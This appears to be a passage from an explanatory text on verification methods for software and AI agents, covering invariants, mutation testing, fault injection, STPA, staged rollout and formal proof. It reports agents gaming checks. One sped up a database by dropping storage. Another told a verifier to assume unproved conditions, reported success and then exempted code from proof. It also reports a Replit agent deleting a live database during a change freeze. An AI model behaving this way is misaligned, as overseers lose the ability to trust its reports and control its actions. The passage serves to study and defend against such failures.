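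Copying a file is an unusually easy case because the right result is known exactly, comparing the copy with it takes little effort, and a second attempt does no harm. Much of the work given to agents has no single right result to compare with. An end-to-end check also detects failures without showing where they occurred.

### Invariants that the system tests while it runs

An invariant is a property that should remain true whatever the system does. For the shop, one invariant is that each order has at most one successful payment. A programmer can write this as a query over the shop's payment records, run it every minute, and have it raise an alarm or suspend payments when it finds a violation. The query detects a duplicate payment whichever part of the system caused it, so nobody has to predict how the parts might interact.

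*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by violating the requirement to store data. The result passed its tests. A suitable invariant would be that every record the database has confirmed survives a restart. A small program could test this by saving a record, restarting a copy of the database and looking for the record.

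Testing an invariant detects harm after it has begun, so the interval between tests matters. If the shop takes 600 orders an hour and starts billing them all twice, an hourly test may find 600 wrong bills, while a test every minute may find about 10. Frequent tests use computing power and can raise false alarms. For example, a query that adds up all accounts during a transfer may find money missing because the money has left one account but not yet reached the other. Like any specification, a list of invariants covers only what somebody thought to include.

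### Comparison with an independent measurement

An invariant calculated from the system's own records can't reveal an error that all the records share. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this more generally. If two situations leave identical records but the system has kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only those records can judge both correctly, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry with plausible authors, title and journal, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker has to search the literature.

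The independent measurement can be simple. If the Vancouver exchange had recalculated its index from share prices every evening, the error would never have exceeded one day's loss, about 1.3 points.

Li and colleagues also give a rule for how often to compare. Suppose each step is right with probability at least p, provided that the earlier steps were right, and a team wants at least a probability τ that the whole stretch between two comparisons is free of errors. The number of steps L in a stretch must then satisfy pᴸ ≥ τ, so the longest stretch is

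L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p at 95% and τ at 50%, the team should compare at least once every 13 steps. If p is 90%, it should compare at least every 6. Measuring p on short tasks may give a value that is too high, because steps can be harder within a long task than on their own.

More frequent comparisons do not automatically make the final result more reliable. In Li and colleagues' example of a 100-step task, each comparison corrects an existing error 99% of the time. The chance that at least one comparison leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8% with eight comparisons and at most 1% with a single comparison at the end. Frequent comparisons help by finding an error while little other work depends on it. The 1% limit also depends on people being able to correct 100 steps of interdependent work as easily as 13, which is unlikely.

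Li and colleagues recommend a check before any irreversible action, whatever the schedule. They cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database while changes were forbidden. A later comparison would have confirmed the loss but not prevented it.

### Testing the checks themselves

The simplest way to see whether a check works is to give it something defective. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant counts as killed if at least one test fails on it.

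Take the shop that charges for delivery on orders under £30, and suppose its tests check that an order of £20 pays for delivery and one of £40 does not. These tests run every line and both outcomes of the decision. A mutation tool then changes "less than 30" to "30 or less". Both tests still pass, which reveals that nobody tested an order of exactly £30. The mutation score is

mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

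An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. For example, if a loop counts up by ones and stops when it reaches 10, changing the rule to "10 or more" makes no difference. No tool can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to review the mutants that survive the tests.

Many companies instead rely on coverage, the share of a program that its tests run. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 sets of tests by randomly sampling the existing tests of five large Java programs. Sets with higher coverage usually detected more mutants (small faults deliberately added to the code), but they also contained more tests. For one program, the correlation between coverage and mutants detected was between 0.80 and 0.85 overall, but fell to about zero among sets of the same size.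 For another, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They concluded that low coverage can reveal untested code, but high coverage doesn't show the tests are good.

Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues in disputing this method. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), they argue that comparing sets of equal size can hide a real relationship. For one of the faults they studied, 42% of the available tests could detect it. A random set of ten tests would miss such a fault only about once in 230 tries. Nearly every set detects it, whatever its coverage, so the correlation between coverage and detection is close to zero.

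Chen and colleagues therefore built test sets step by step for 231 real faults, adding tests that increased coverage, tests that caught more planted defects (mutants), or random tests. For sets of equal size, selecting tests by coverage or by mutants worked better than random selection. The best method was to add tests for coverage until it was complete, then for mutants. Despite the dispute, both studies suggest that a team with full coverage should go on to plant defects.

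The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing it takes, since every mutant needs its own test run. Google runs more than 500 million tests a day on about two billion lines of code, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), so testing every possible mutant is impractical. Google's tool mutates only the lines that a programmer has just changed. It then shows some of the surviving mutants to the author and reviewers during code review, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). Some survivors don't deserve a new test, because the only test that could kill them would depend on details of the current code and fail whenever someone improved it.

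Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the code, but that code may already be wrong. If an agent has misunderstood a task, tests that check for the wrong answer can still kill many mutants and get a high score.

Planting defects can also measure how often human reviewers miss them. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted defects, their miss rate is about 20%, with a standard error of 6 points. If they also find 12 real defects in the same code, there were probably about 15, so they missed about three. This estimate assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder. Planted defects can also show how often two checks miss the same defect.

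### Fault injection

Mutation testing puts deliberate errors in a program's code, while fault injection leaves the code unchanged and disturbs the program's surroundings, for instance by cutting a connection or filling a disk.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Their tool duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short, and returned errors for operations that would have succeeded. One of the programs kept a snapshot of its data and a log of later events. If the operating system briefly couldn't open the snapshot after a crash, perhaps because too many files were open, the program treated the snapshot as missing and answered requests as if the earlier operations had never happened. An ordinary test would be unlikely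 to find this bug, because opening a file almost always works.

Testing one fault at a time isn't enough, because some failures, like the Microsoft outage of November 2026, need three ordinary conditions at once. Twenty possible faults form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testers have to choose which combinations to try. The size of a fault also matters, because a service that recovers from a one-second interruption may stay down after a ten-second one.

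Injecting faults into a live system can cause an outage, but a test copy with little traffic may not have the same weaknesses. One compromise is to start with a copy, then move to a small part of the live system, with someone ready to stop the test.

### Hazard analysis from the whole downward

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can begin before there is anything to test. It is a method based on Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control, and it has four steps:

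1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise, and add a rule to prevent it.

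Take the computer-controlled reactor that overheated after a gearbox alarm. The hazard is that the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling water removes it. One control action is raising the flow of water:

| Dangerous case | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The computer adds catalyst but doesn't raise the flow | Nothing removes the extra heat |
| The computer raises the flow while the reactor is still cold | The reaction stalls, and unreacted material builds up |
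| The computer raises the flow too late | The temperature is already climbing |
| The computer stops raising the flow partway | The flow is too low for the catalyst already added |

The last row describes the actual accident. An analyst who asked what could stop the increase in flow partway would find the instruction to hold all settings whenever an alarm sounds. A better rule is for the computer to stop adding catalyst after any alarm but keep raising the flow until it matches the amount of catalyst already there. Neither finding the problem nor fixing it requires anyone to foresee that a gearbox will run low on oil.

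Most of the evidence for STPA comes from case studies. Finding a hazard with STPA doesn't show that another method would have missed it, so STPA's advantage over other methods is less certain than the value of planting defects. STPA also takes a lot of experts' time. A system with 50 control actions raises 200 questions at the third step, and the answer to each may depend on what else is happening. The analysis will also miss any connection that the diagram leaves out.

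### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small share of its users and compares them with the rest before releasing it more widely. With automatic rollback, the system returns to the previous version if the measurements get worse. This works well for defects that cause problems quickly and often. If 0.1% of requests normally fail and a change doubles that, the increase reaches three times the usual random variation after about 9,000 requests, which a busy service may receive within seconds.

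CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed computers immediately, so sending it to a few thousand machines first would have exposed the defect. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the fix. Rolling back an update also can't recall emails already sent or restore data the new version destroyed.

Staged release is much weaker against latent defects. If a defect causes trouble only under conditions that coincide once every 120 days on average, a four-week release has about a 21% chance of meeting them. The system can also be safer during a partial release than after a full one. While only 1% of the servers have a defect, the others can take over their work, so the kind of cascade that hit Microsoft can't start.

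Engineers can inject faults during the release to create the rare conditions. They can also keep the switches that turn off old changes, but ten switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will have tested most of them.

The same choice arises for agents that save lessons from their work as notes or procedures for later tasks. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, point out that adopting a lesson early means relying on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader testing but delays any benefit. A successful repair doesn't show that the lesson drawn from it is right. They recommend comparing the updated agent with an unchanged copy on tasks neither has seen.

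### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a verifier checks the proof that the code meets it. For example, a proof that CrowdStrike's sensor never read past the end of a list would have ruled out the crash for every possible pattern.

The systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined all had such proofs. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that keep the copies of the data consistent, which are hard to get right. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 bugs in the corresponding parts. The unverified systems are larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

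Eleven of the 16 bugs arose where the verified code interacted with the network or the disk, or ran into the limits of memory. In one system, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can deliver a packet twice, so a late duplicate could overwrite newer data. In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the proof was valid, but nobody had shown that its assumption held.

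Two more bugs were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. One tool did not detect when the program that searches for proofs had crashed, and it then reported that any code was correct, even code that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues also applied the idea of mutation testing to a specification. They changed seven lines of one system to disable its protection against processing a request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to guarantee that protection.

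Until recently, cost was the main obstacle to formal proof. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), Huang, Ebersold and colleagues described considerable disagreement about whether it was practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI has changed that quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines to verify the core encryption of the messaging app Signal. That proof covers the machine instructions,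 so it doesn't depend on the compiler translating the program correctly.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what AI-written proofs miss. Under Philipp's supervision, agents wrote security software and proved 49,280 conditions about it. Philipp estimates that similar work by hand would have taken 20 to 40 times as much human time, but this estimate rests on a single comparison between six hours of supervision and six weeks of a junior developer's work.

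In one program, the agent swapped two items in the formula for encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order, so every proof succeeded. When the program talked to OpenSSH, which was written independently, the connection opened but the first encrypted message failed. For most modules, the agents had proved only that the code would not crash or misuse memory. The agent also sometimes evaded the verifier. When it couldn't prove a condition, it told the verifier to assume it and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, it marked parts of the code as exempt from proof.

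### Who checks the specification?

A sound verifier removes the need to read 180 million lines of proof, but someone still has to know what those lines prove. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 581 exercises in writing specifications, starts from the view that knowing what has been proved is becoming the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree in *The proof is in the spec*, although their company sells verification services.

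*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the original items. One part of the paper's benchmark has 182 cases in which the formal specification does not match the English description, and all of them pass the verifier.

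In one study, an AI model translated each specification into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compared the translation with the request. A model that has read "sort this list" tends to find sorting in the specification even when it isn't there, and the first model can't make that mistake because it hasn't read the request. The method scored 88% to 93% in four formal languages, where the score is the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. A single model that saw both texts and had the same hints scored 83% to 89%.

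Most of the gain came from accepting more good specifications. In one language, Lean, the method rejected 88.4% of bad ones, down from 95.9% with the single model, so it missed nearly three times as many. If a false pass does more harm than a false alarm, the single model may be the better choice there. The examples are also textbook programs and competition problems, and the researchers introduced the errors mostly by making small edits. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) instead combines testing and proof in one tool, so people can try a specification on examples.

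The verifier can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of a theorem whose real proof is enormous. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that a successful check in Lean is important evidence, but AI-written Lean code still needs some further tests.

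Testing remains useful after a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running a verified compression program on vast numbers of generated inputs, which exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The program itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the result quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026). The tests found two bugs in all, both outside what the proofs covered.

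### When safeguards do harm

Perrow warned that every safety device is another part that can interact with the rest. Ariane's shutdown rule switched off two healthy units, and Microsoft's automatic rerouting overloaded the servers that were still working. A safeguard that only reports problems can't cause this kind of damage directly. Engineers can first run a new safeguard in report-only mode to see when it would have acted.

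Safeguards can also make people less careful. The MIT programmers left out a final check because they knew about the checksums on each hop. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of defects, and a company adds an automatic check that independently misses 20%. Together they should miss 2%. But if the reviewers relax and start missing half of the defects, the two together miss 10%, the same share the reviewers missed before the company added the check.

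False alarms also wear people down. If a monitor runs 10,000 tests a day and 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, its operators get about 300 false alarms a month. If one real problem occurs that month, they may already have stopped checking the alarms.

These objections apply to some safeguards more than others. A checksum adds little complexity and almost never raises a false alarm, while an automatic system that restarts servers needs its own hazard analysis. Any check should also report a failure if it can't run. The faulty verification tool reported success instead, as did the 67 checks in the personal assistant that passed for months without running any code.

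### Spending a limited checking budget

A team can compare safeguards by what each would catch that existing checks miss. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 reach users with a defect. A second review takes half an hour and catches half of the defects that got past the first. The riskiest 50 changes contain four of the 10 defects. With other invented numbers for an invariant on payments, the comparison looks like this:

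| Safeguard | Hours a month | Defects caught | Hours per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second review of every change | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| Second review of the riskiest 50 | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Invariant on payments | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The team should also weigh defects by the harm they do, since a double payment does more harm than a misplaced button. It can't simply add the rows, because two safeguards may catch the same defects. The team can get the real numbers from past incidents and planted defects.

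Such a table favours frequent, visible problems. Rare disasters may not appear in the company's records, so part of the budget should go to hazard analysis, fault injection and checks before irreversible actions. Where mistakes are reversible, spending on faster recovery may help more than adding another check. Formal proof is most worthwhile for small parts that seldom change and that many others depend on, provided the specification is short enough for people to read and debate.

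The same reasoning applies to removing a check. Before dropping one to save money, a team can plant defects and count how many only that check catches. That count is much better evidence of the check's value than a year without incidents.
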